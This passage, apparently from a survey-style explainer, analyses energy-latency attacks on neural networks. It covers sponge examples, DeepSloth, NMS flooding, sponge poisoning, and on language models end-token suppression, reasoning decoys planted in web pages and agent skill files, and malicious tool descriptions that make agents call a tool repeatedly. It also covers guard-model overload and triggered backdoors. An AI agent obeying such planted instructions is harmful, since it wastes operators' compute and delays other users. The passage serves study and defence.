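where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation that the network recorded for that filter during training. In common networks, θ is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.2. If a flat picture's responses all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, every one of them passes and none becomes zero. If a detailed photograph's responses are spread evenly between −3 and 3, only 53% pass.

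This explanation lets an attacker skip the slow search. On ResNet-18, ordinary photographs left 59% of the values after ReLU non-zero, and the original gradient-based attack raised this to 67%, taking about 27 minutes per picture. Müller and Quiring reached 71% almost instantly by generating nearly uniform pictures. They also picked the 100 photographs with the highest share of non-zero values from a standard collection of 50,000, and these averaged 68%. A filter that rejects strange-looking inputs would be unlikely to stop a photograph with a large expanse of sky.

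Better attacks on sparsity are possible but difficult. The attacker controls only the input, which has less influence on deeper layers, and an image that makes one filter's output less sparse may not do the same for another's.

Spiking neural networks are more exposed because their units communicate through brief pulses, and chips built for them use energy mainly when a pulse arrives. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Gu et al., 2026) reports that altering each input separately raised the number of pulse-handling operations by factors of 1.5 to 2.6 and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged. Reusing a single alteration on every input raised the number by factors of only 1.09 to 1.24 and changed more predictions.

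### Keeping a network from stopping early

Some networks save work by varying the amount of computation they use for each input. A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached at several depths. If one classifier's confidence is high enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. A clear picture of a dog might be classified at the first exit, while a picture of a dog half hidden behind a fence might need the whole network.

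Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, developed an attack on these networks called DeepSloth. Standard adversarial examples, which change a picture slightly to make a model mislabel it, don't reliably slow such a network down. They often make it confidently wrong, and a confidently wrong network still stops early. DeepSloth makes every exit uncertain instead. For a network with *m* labels, the attacker looks for a small change *v* to the picture *x* that minimises

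Σ *L*(*F*ᵢ(*x* + *v*), (1/*m*, …, 1/*m*))

The sum runs over the early exits. *F*ᵢ gives the confidence scores at exit *i*, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the scores match the target. With ten labels, the attack pushes each score towards 10%, which is too low for the network to stop at an early exit. In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 3% of its full range.

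The researchers scored how well a network uses its exits, from 0 if it never stops early to nearly 1 if it almost always stops very early. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, DeepSloth lowered the score of the network MSDNet from 0.89 to 0.06. It also cut the network's accuracy from 85% to 17%, which users would probably notice. A version designed to preserve accuracy lowered a different network's score to 0.02, while its accuracy fell only from about 88% to 81%.

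Early exits are useful when a small device shares the work with a cloud server. The device runs the network up to the first exit and sends a picture to the cloud only if its confidence is low. Hong and colleagues estimated that a round trip to the cloud takes about 11 milliseconds, and calculated the average delay with and without the attack. Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with more classes, is harder, so the device sends pictures to the cloud more often even without an attack.

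| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures sent to the cloud, no attack | 5% | 67% |
| Pictures sent to the cloud, DeepSloth | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average delay, no attack | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Average delay, DeepSloth | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in latency as 1.5 to 5 times. Gu and colleagues point out that this figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends altering each picture, not with the normal delay, as readers could easily assume. On CIFAR-10, the attack adds 10.5 milliseconds, about five times as long as the attacker spends. Compared with the normal delay, the amplification factor is about 20 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for Tiny ImageNet.

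The headline number therefore indicates whether the attack is worth the attacker's effort, while the amplification factor measures the harm to the victim. On CIFAR-10, the cloud server also receives about 19 times as many images as usual, which may matter more to its owner than an 11-millisecond delay.

These results assume an attacker who has the network's parameters and alters each picture separately. A single alteration that works on any picture takes less effort to use but is much weaker. It lowered MSDNet's score on CIFAR-10 only from 0.89 to 0.85. DeepSloth pictures can also affect networks that save computation in a different way. SkipNet, which skips blocks of layers in the middle of a network, normally avoids about half of its computation, but pictures made to attack MSDNet reduced that saving to about 32%.

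Other attacks target vision transformers that divide a picture into tokens and drop those that seem unimportant. One, DeSparsify, makes the network keep every token, which increases its arithmetic by 44% to 100% without changing the prediction, according to Gu and colleagues. As with sparsity, the attack can add roughly as much work as the network normally skips. If the network usually skips half its work, the attack can about double what it does.

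### Flooding an object detector with boxes

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. It first proposes many candidate boxes, and several usually surround the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates:

1. Discard boxes with low confidence scores.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest score.
3. Compare it with every other remaining box, and remove those that overlap it too much.
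4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left to process.

In an ordinary street scene, NMS finishes quickly because each box it keeps removes many others. The worst case for the detector is a large number of confident boxes that barely overlap. Hardly any are removed, so NMS compares almost every box with every other. For *n* boxes, that takes

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and nearly 50 million for 10,000. An attacker therefore wants the detector to see thousands of small, separate objects that aren't there.

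*Phantom Sponges* (2022) introduced an attack of this kind on YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. It uses a single pattern of small pixel changes that the attacker can add to any picture. The pattern creates phantom objects but preserves the detections of real ones, so checking that the detector still finds every car and pedestrian might not reveal the attack. However, anyone who looked at the final output would see the phantom boxes. The paper's experiments used digital images, not a pattern placed in front of a real camera.

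*Overload* (2023) found that the time NMS takes on graphics processors depends largely on how many boxes enter it. The attack raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible, concentrating on areas of the image where it can create more of them. According to Gu and colleagues, it made a single image take up to ten times as long to process. The paper calls the attack "NMS-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on one particular version of NMS, but it still needs a detector that sorts through candidate boxes.

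A large increase in the number of candidate boxes may cause only a moderate delay. Gu and colleagues describe *Groundswell*, an attack that raised the number of boxes in one YOLO model from 101 to about 19,000, or 188 times as many. Total processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7. The network that proposes the boxes takes about the same time however many there are, and a graphics processor can compare many boxes at once.

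*Groundswell* also shows how difficult it is to slow a detector without changing its results. At the setting that caused the longest delay, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had originally found. A gentler setting preserved 64% of them, but processing took only 24.0 milliseconds. The attacker needs to know the target well, since patterns made for one version of YOLO generally don't work on another.

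### Planting the cost in the model itself

An attacker who can tamper with the model doesn't need special inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that pays someone else to train its classifier. The company checks the finished model's accuracy but has no particular reason to check how many zeros it produces. The attack also works if the attacker controls only some of the training updates, as a participant in federated learning might.

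The dishonest trainer minimises

prediction error − λ × *E*

where *E* approximates the number of non-zero activations and λ sets how much they count. For each activation φ, the trainer adds

φ² / (φ² + σ)

to *E*, where σ is a small constant. If σ is 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing, one of 0.1 adds 0.99, and one of 10 adds almost exactly 1. The trainer therefore gains much more from making many activations slightly positive than from making a few very large. Cinà and colleagues first tried rewarding large activations, as the original gradient-based sponge attack does. In most cases, energy use hardly rose or even fell, and one classifier's accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

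Their own method worked much better. The table gives results from the zero-skipping simulator when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates. The energy ratio is the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it, so a ratio of 1 means that skipping no longer saves energy.

| Pictures and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy increase |
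|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.75 → 0.92 | 1.23× |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.69 → 0.89 | 1.30× |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.77 → 0.97 | 1.26× |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.71 → 0.96 | 1.35× |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.46× |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.63 → 0.98 | 1.57× |

The largest increase, 1.57, is close to that network's maximum of about 1.59. Controlling 5% of the updates instead of 15% made little difference.

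Sponge poisoning raises energy use much more than sponge examples do on image classifiers, because the attacker can change the whole network instead of looking for a picture that suits its filters. Every ordinary picture then takes more energy to process, so a defence that checks for strange or repeated inputs finds nothing. The amplification factor also fails to reveal the attack if the company measures it only on the poisoned model, because all inputs use about the same energy and the result is close to 1. The company needs to compare against a clean version of the model, which it may not have.

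A limit on energy use might not reveal the attack either. The clean ratios in the table range from 0.63 to 0.77, so the company can't easily tell what is normal for its model. The attacker can also lower λ to stay under a known limit.

The company could repair the model by training it further with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards zeros. In the tests, this reduced the energy use of both CelebA networks below its original level. But it took about as much computation as training a new model, and the company had outsourced the training because it lacked the computing capacity.

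SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, needs no control over training. The attacker takes a trained model and changes its biases, the constants a layer adds to its results before ReLU. Raising a bias turns some negative values positive, so ReLU produces fewer zeros. The attacker runs a small sample of data through the model, starts with the bias whose values are most negative on average, and raises it in steps. If accuracy falls too far or energy use drops, the attacker undoes the last step and moves on to the next bias.

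The attack requires less than 1% of the training data but raises energy use by at most 13%. The attacker could upload the altered model to a public hosting service, where other people would download it and pay for the extra energy.

Attackers can also slow an object detector by tampering with its parameters in memory. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that accesses memory cells so often that it flips single bits in neighbouring cells, where the parameters are stored. Flipping 31 bits slowed the detector by a factor of 20.4, again without any unusual input.

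Other attackers plant a backdoor that makes the model use extra computation only when a picture contains a secret trigger. Tests on ordinary pictures would show normal accuracy and energy use. An input check could in principle catch the trigger, but only if the defender knew what to look for.

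## How are language-model services and agents overloaded?

An attacker can undo the optimizations that reduce an image classifier's work, but can't make it do much more work than its design allows. A language model has no such built-in limit, because its work depends on how much text it writes.

### Why the model's own output sets the cost

A server handles each request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it generates the reply token by token until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the maximum length set by the operator.

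Suppose, as a simplification, that the end-of-sequence token has the same probability *p* at every step. With a maximum of *L* tokens, the average length of a reply is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ) / *p*

If *p* is 0.01 and the maximum is 1,000 tokens, the average reply has about 100. If an attacker's prompt lowers *p* to 0.0005, the average rises to about 787, even though the prompt may be no longer than an ordinary one.

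Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the average cost of one token. Reasoning tokens are the working that some models write before their answer, and providers often hide them from the user. The formula understates the cost of very long replies, because the model consults stored data about all earlier tokens whenever it generates a new one. Customers who pay by the token bear the cost of their own long replies. Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider bears it.

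Gu and colleagues describe NMTSloth, an early attack on translation models. It looks for a tiny change to a sentence, such as one altered character, that delays the end-of-sequence token. Across three public translators, these changes raised response times on a graphics processor by 76% to 1,953%. Developers' length limits allowed such delays, since 1,370 of 1,455 translation models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

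### Delaying the end of a reply

Engorgio applies the same idea to large language models. It uses the model's parameters to find a prompt that keeps the end-of-sequence token unlikely throughout the reply. According to Gu and colleagues, these prompts made open models produce replies about 2 to 13 times as long as usual, typically filling over 90% of the permitted length. Finding one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 165 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, and an attacker can reuse the prompt. On fine-tuned versions of the same model, the prompts lengthened replies less, to about 1.5 to 2.5 times the usual length.

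The amplification factor depends heavily on the operator's settings. If ordinary replies have 300 tokens and the maximum is 3,000, an attack that reaches the maximum has an amplification factor of 10. Raising the maximum to 6,000 could double the factor even if the attack stayed the same.

Engorgio did badly against models whose parameters the attacker couldn't use. When Liu and colleagues sent its prompts to ten models, the replies averaged only 283 to 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt. Even an attacker who can use the parameters has less influence over the end-of-sequence token as the reply grows. A later attack, LoopLLM, pushes the model into repeating itself, so the next token becomes highly predictable and the reply rarely ends. Gu and colleagues report that LoopLLM's replies filled over 90% of the permitted length, against about 20% for attacks that only delay the end-of-sequence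 token.

An attacker can overload a model without writing the prompt. Verbose Images makes small changes to pictures that cause the models describing them to write about eight times as much. DrainCode plants text in the code collections that programming assistants search. This made the assistants' output 3 to 10 times as long, but raised response time by only 85% and energy use by only 49%.

### Making a model reason for longer

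Reasoning models are more vulnerable to overload because they may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. They can also waste tokens without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models repeated their reasoning when a question lacked a necessary premise, instead of declining to answer.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls only material that an application reads, such as a web page. The attacker tests a decoy problem on the application's model or a similar one, then plants it in that material. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model retrieves the page, works through the decoy and then answers. The user sees a normal answer, and the application's owner pays for the extra tokens.

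Some easier problems were better decoys than the most difficult ones. Across three models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps leads a model to detect mistakes, go back and try again. Their main tests used Markov decision process problems, which involve repeatedly calculating the value of being in each of several states.

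The table shows results for OpenAI's o1 model. SQuAD and FreshQA are collections of factual questions, and the other three tasks require reasoning about a long story or description.

| Task | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× |
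| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |

The decoy added 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every case. The ratio varies because the ordinary questions needed very different amounts of reasoning, and the often-quoted factor of 46 comes from the easiest ones. The model's accuracy changed by no more than eight percentage points on any task. On GPT-5, decoys that matched the page's subject increased reasoning by a factor of up to 27.7, but some answers mentioned the decoy.

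A 2026 revision of the paper added coding agents, which write and run programs. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in code, in README files and in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Decoys in skill files worked best, raising reasoning tokens by a factor of 12.7 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 for Codex running GPT-5.4, and 2.8 for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17.) The finished programs still passed all their tests. Claude Code's output tokens rose by a factor of 4.2, more than its reasoning tokens did. Agents under attack often wrote extra files to solve the decoys, so counting only reasoning tokens can leave out much of the added computation.

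Newer models didn't resist the attack any better. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. This doesn't prove that Fable 5 is more vulnerable, since it may reason at greater length about everything. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's models, because o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens on ordinary FreshQA questions. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610.

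### Finding long replies with query access only

An attacker can also search for prompts that produce long replies by sending prompts and counting the tokens that come back. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this search practical by adjusting a list of only 20 numbers, which a fixed formula expands into the embeddings of a 20-token prompt. The program converts the embeddings to text with another model's public vocabulary, sends the text to the target, and favours the lists that produced the longest replies.

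The experiments cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens. For four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the program used 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose reply reached this limit, which cost about $0.10 for Gemini. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens. A prompt made for one model rarely worked on an unrelated one, where most replies had fewer than 800 tokens.

Li and colleagues also report that the attack can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal, but they measured this on their own servers. On commercial services, they measured only the length of the replies. One of their servers, with four consumer graphics processors, ran out of memory after about 80 attack prompts sent at ten a minute.

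ReasoningBomb uses a language model to write the prompts. Better prompts take longer to test. On Liu and colleagues' server, a complete reply took 23 seconds for the weakest test prompt and 191 seconds for the strongest. They therefore trained a small network to predict the length of a reply from an open model's hidden state after it had read the prompt. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The prompt-writing model then learned by reinforcement learning to produce short puzzles with long predicted replies. To use the finished puzzles, the attacker needs only query access to the target.

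The researchers tried the puzzles on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. With prompts of up to 256 tokens, replies averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. Results ranged from 2,689 tokens on Kimi K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2.

The paper also reports a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the reply and the length of the attacker's prompt. In the version with the shortest prompts, about 60 tokens of input produced 17,096 tokens of output. This ratio is useful for judging the attacker's effort, but it isn't an amplification factor, because harmless questions can also have high ratios. For example, a 10-token question with a 500-token answer has a ratio of 50.

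Even the factor of six to seven depends on which prompts count as ordinary. Problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition produced an average of 11,926 tokens, and the attack's replies were only about 1.6 times as long.

### Why long replies may not delay other users

Liu and colleagues estimated the harm to other users by simulating a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. When one request in ten was an attack and replies could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, the server completed 4.3 ordinary requests per minute instead of 8.5. But modern language-model servers handle many requests at once.

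Language-model servers handle many requests at once by batching them. Much of decoding time is spent fetching the model's parameters from memory, so it is more efficient to fetch them once and generate the next token for many requests together. In static batching, no new request can start until the longest reply in the batch is finished, whereas in continuous batching the server updates the batch after every token, so new requests can replace finished ones. If a batch has 16 places and one reply runs to thousands of tokens, the server can keep using the other 15 places for short requests.

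Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how much protection this gives. They used LoopLLM to generate long replies on a server running vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were attacks, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their replies, and the gap between later tokens grew by about 7%.

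### Filling the memory that users share

The slightly longer gap between tokens came from the key-value cache. For each token so far, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at the next step. The number of bytes that each token takes up is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number uses 147,456 bytes of key-value cache per token, so a request that reaches 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. Requests on the same graphics processor share its memory, and each decoding step reads the cache of every active request.

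Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack exhausts this memory. In the fill stage, requests with long replies occupy the cache until the server has no room for the next request in the queue. By default, vLLM admits requests in order, so smaller ones further back have to wait even if they would fit. In the squeeze stage, the attacker adds small requests while the memory is nearly full. The server then has to pause a running request, remove its cache, and later rebuild or reload it. The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from the time between tokens in the replies they receive, because a fuller cache takes longer to read.

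The table shows the average time, in seconds, that ordinary users waited for their first token. ExtendAttack is an earlier method that hides extra decoding puzzles in ordinary questions.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

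Fill and Squeeze made the wait about 68 to 742 times as long, and each run cost the attacker less than $1. Gu and colleagues quote a lower range of 20 to 280 times, including in the paper's introduction, but the measurements support the higher range.

Long replies can still cause delays under continuous batching. In some tests, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused delays of several seconds because they, too, could fill the memory. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts. Combining the two raised the wait on that model to 16.08 seconds.

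All these delays occurred on a single graphics processor with vLLM's default settings and no limit on any one customer's share of the memory. The attacker had also trained the memory estimator on a matching system. When the researchers spread the model over eight processors, the extra memory defeated the attack. A large provider is therefore a much harder target than the table suggests, though less so at busy times. In a test based on real traffic records, heavy ordinary use had already filled part of the memory, which cut the attacker's costs by about 40%.

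### Overloading a few experts

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain several separate networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, which saves most of the computation that all eight would require. Operators often place the experts on different graphics processors. All the processors must finish a layer before the model can continue, so the busiest one determines how long the layer takes.

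Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that highly repetitive text puts most of the work on a few experts. The repeated tokens have almost identical hidden states, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same place while other processors sit idle. Suppose a model uses *k* experts per token and an operator spreads its experts over *D* processors, with *m* on each. The busiest processor can then receive at most

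min(*k*, *m*) / (*k* / *D*)

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral on eight processors, *k* is 2, *m* is 1 and *D* is 8, so the limit is 1 / (2/8) = 4.

In a controlled test on eight processors, Mixtral took 2.48 times as long to produce its first token when every request in a batch was an attack, and 1.61 times as long when half were. The 1.61-fold delay affects ordinary users whose requests share a batch with the attacker's. When the whole batch is an attack, the delay affects users waiting for the next batch.

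Huang and colleagues compared their attack prompts with normal prompts of the same length on a commercial service. The first token took 25.8 seconds to arrive for the attack prompts and 5.3 seconds for the normal ones, a ratio of about 4.9 with a 95% confidence interval starting at 3.06. Gu and colleagues mistakenly report that lower bound as the increase in latency on Mixtral-8x7B, which was a different test. Huang and colleagues sent requests slowly to avoid disrupting the commercial service, so they measured only the attacker's own delay. They also couldn't see how the provider had arranged the experts, so the controlled test is better evidence of the cause.

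Models with many small experts suffered less on eight processors but lost this advantage on larger systems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. When every request was an attack, its wait rose by a factor of 1.22 on eight processors and 2.15 on 32. DeepSeek runs its V3 model at this larger scale, spreading the experts over 32 processors during prefill. The attack causes its delay during prefill, before the reply begins, so it works even if the reply has only one token.

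### Multiplying an agent's tool calls

A maximum length limits the computation needed for one reply, but an agent may generate many replies for a single task. If each reply can have up to *M* tokens and the agent generates *n* replies, the total can reach *n* × *M* tokens.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their attacker controls a server that provides a tool. The attacker keeps the tool's name and function but changes its descriptions and messages to instruct the agent to call it repeatedly and include a long piece of text each time. The server returns the real result only after the last call, and the agent can then answer the user's question correctly.

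Across six models and two sets of tasks, agents under attack wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task, which was 66 to 658 times as many as usual. As with OverThink, the ratio depended mostly on how many tokens the agent normally wrote. Mistral Large had the highest ratio because it normally wrote only 87 tokens, although its 57,255 tokens were the lowest total under attack in the experiment. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens on the other set of tasks, but its ratio was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298.

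In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack lengthened the chain of calls and the agent still completed the task. Without the attack, agents completed 84% to 100% of tasks. A user would therefore have little reason to suspect the tool.

The attack also slowed other work on the same machine. Peak use of the key-value cache, typically less than 1%, rose to between 35% and 74%, and an ordinary workload running alongside the agents ran at about half its usual speed. When Zhou and colleagues ran a version of OverThink on the same system, most workloads slowed only slightly or not at all.

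The experiment ran 25 tasks at once in a simulator where tools returned fixed results and each task needed only one tool. An agent with a choice of tools might abandon a tedious one, so the figures may be too high for more complex tasks. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same kind of attack to agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

Agents that call other agents can spread the work across several machines. Gu and colleagues describe Mobius Injection, in which one planted text makes agents call themselves or each other repeatedly. On a single machine, it multiplied the number of calls by up to 51. Across several machines, it multiplied the 95th-percentile delay by up to 229.

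### Turning the guard model into a bottleneck

Many services use a guard model, a separate language model that checks requests or replies for harmful content. If the guard generates reasoning before its verdict, an attacker can prolong that reasoning too. In *From Shield to Target*, Gu and colleagues report using crafted text to make guards generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens and take up to 148 times as long.

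Several agents often share one guard, so a single poisoned document can delay all of them. If the operator blocks requests that the guard hasn't checked in time, the outage lasts longer, but letting them through gives the attacker a way around the safety check.

### Preventing a model from ending its reply

An attacker who can tamper with a model can suppress its end-of-sequence token without finding a new prompt for each attack. In one poisoning attack that Gu and colleagues describe, corrupting less than 1% of the training data made the model keep writing without ever producing the token whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. The attack worked in every test, and further safety training based on human feedback did not remove the weakness.

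BitHydra flips individual bits in the stored parameters of a finished model. In a common 16-bit format, one flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768. BitHydra searches for the flips that most reduce the probability of the end-of-sequence token. In each of ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, one to four flips were enough to make the reply to every prompt continue until it reached a limit set outside the model.

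Changing bits in a provider's memory is much harder than sending a prompt, and the result is easy to notice because even a simple greeting gets a maximum-length reply. The poisoned model, like the image models with backdoors, is harder to detect. Reloading a clean copy of the parameters would undo the bit flips but wouldn't fix the poisoned model, because its original parameters already contain the fault.

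## When does a slower model become an outage or a large bill?

An amplification factor describes one model or one stage of a system. Whether anyone notices the extra work depends on how much of the total time that part normally takes, how long users can wait, how busy the servers already are, and who pays.

### How one slow stage affects a pipeline

Many systems run several stages in sequence. The camera software in a self-driving car, for example, detects the objects in each frame and then tracks them from one frame to the next. Suppose a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time, and an attack makes that stage take *A* times as long. The whole pipeline then takes

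1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

times as long, provided that the stages run one after another and the attack doesn't affect the others. If a stage that takes a tenth of the total becomes 50 times slower, the whole pipeline becomes only 5.9 times slower.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of slowdown in an attack on tracking. Car software often limits how many boxes the detector can pass on per frame, which weakens attacks that only produce phantom objects. But a tracker keeps a lost object in memory for some time in case it is only hidden, like a pedestrian behind a parked van. SlowTrack makes phantom objects appear in one part of the picture after another, and brings each group back just before the tracker would delete it. If the detector passes on at most *N* boxes per frame and the tracker keeps them for *R* frames, the tracker may have to handle as many as *R* × *N*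 objects.

On average, the attack added 453.8 times the normal tracking time and 28.4 times the normal total time. These increases correspond to *A* − 1 and *f* × (*A* − 1), so dividing the second by the first gives an *f* of about 0.063. The averages therefore fit a pipeline that normally spends about 6% of its time on tracking.

The same calculation gives shares from about 2% to 44% across the 24 combinations of tracker, dataset and graphics processor. In one test of the tracker FairMOT, a 2,648-fold increase in tracking time made the total time 51 times as long. In one test of BoT-SORT, a 52-fold increase in tracking time made the total 23 times as long.

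### The slowdown needed to miss a deadline

Let *T* be the pipeline's normal time and *D* its deadline. The pipeline misses the deadline when *T* × (1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)) is greater than *D*, which means that

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

Suppose a pipeline normally takes 40 milliseconds and has a 100-millisecond deadline. If the attacked stage accounts for 6.3% of the normal time, the attacker must make it about 25 times slower for the pipeline to miss the deadline. If the stage accounts for 44%, making it 4.4 times slower is enough.

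Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks describes an attack, TrackFlood, that caused missed deadlines in one test but not in another. TrackFlood targets trackers that run after a newer kind of detector that doesn't need NMS to remove duplicate boxes. With each pixel's change limited to 3% of its range, a pipeline using the tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. In a stress test that allowed changes of up to 13%, a pipeline using another tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

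The effect of a missed deadline depends on the system's fallback. Ma and colleagues fed their measured delays into a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under two earlier attacks on detectors and none without an attack. A car that stopped safely whenever its perception was late would have lost service instead of crashing.

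Ma and colleagues left open whether SlowTrack would work outside digital images. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested a related attack by projecting patterns into driving scenes and filming them from a moving vehicle, and measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds. That is long enough to matter on a road, but the attacker needs a projector at the scene, and the collisions reported for this attack were also simulated.

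### An independent test of attacks on detectors

Researchers disagree about whether attacks on NMS itself can cause a harmful delay. *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) retested four of these attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, with an evaluation framework called EVADE. The tests covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three file formats for deployed models.

The attacks failed on other versions of YOLO and on other sizes of the same version. The reusable pattern from Phantom Sponges also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. But converting a model to another file format didn't stop the attacks, and Overload still worked on models whose numbers had been rounded to 8 bits.

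According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, EVADE reached its conclusion about delay by calculation, without running every attack on every platform. The researchers timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes, then worked out how many boxes it would take to exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, the models couldn't produce enough boxes to exceed these limits. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 can send NMS up to 25,000 candidate boxes, enough to take two seconds, while YOLOv8 can send only 8,000, which kept the time below 500 milliseconds.

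Earlier measurements don't fit easily with this. *Overload* reports that its attack made a YOLOv5 detector take about 13 times its normal 16.4 milliseconds, or roughly 213, on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. *Can't Slow me Down* found that the same attack still increased running time by factors of 1.1 to 13.5 on detectors converted to formats designed for speed. A running time of 213 milliseconds breaks a 100-millisecond limit but not a 500-millisecond one, so the disagreement is partly about which deadline is realistic.

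Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that these attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy", but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that an attacker who doesn't know the exact model will probably fail, and that a YOLO detector on a graphics processor with a generous deadline is fairly safe. The study covered only one family of detectors and didn't test tracker attacks such as SlowTrack. It also left out DetStorm, a projector attack with reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds, because its code wasn't public.

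### Queues near full capacity

On a shared server, a slow request also delays the requests behind it. Suppose a server can handle 10 ordinary requests per second and receives 8, so its load is 0.8. If 5% of those requests cost ten times as much as the rest, the average cost rises to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

and the load rises to 0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16. Work now arrives faster than the server can do it. The backlog grows by 1.6 ordinary requests' worth of work every second, so a user who arrives after one minute waits about 9.6 seconds, and one who arrives after ten minutes waits about 96. The queue grows without limit for as long as the attack lasts. Expensive requests would need to make up only 2.8% of the traffic to use all the spare capacity.

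Waiting times rise sharply even before the load reaches 1. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random service times, the average wait is

ρ / (μ × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the load and μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second. For this server, the average wait is 0.4 seconds at a load of 0.8, 0.9 seconds at 0.9, and 9.9 seconds at 0.99. A service that runs close to capacity to save money is therefore much easier to disrupt than one with plenty of spare machines.

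### Pushing work onto a shared cloud model

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that classifies easy pictures on a small device and sends difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud. The device's model takes 1.3 milliseconds per picture and the cloud model takes 27.4. The device sends a picture to the cloud when the probabilities its model gives to the two most likely labels differ by less than 0.72.

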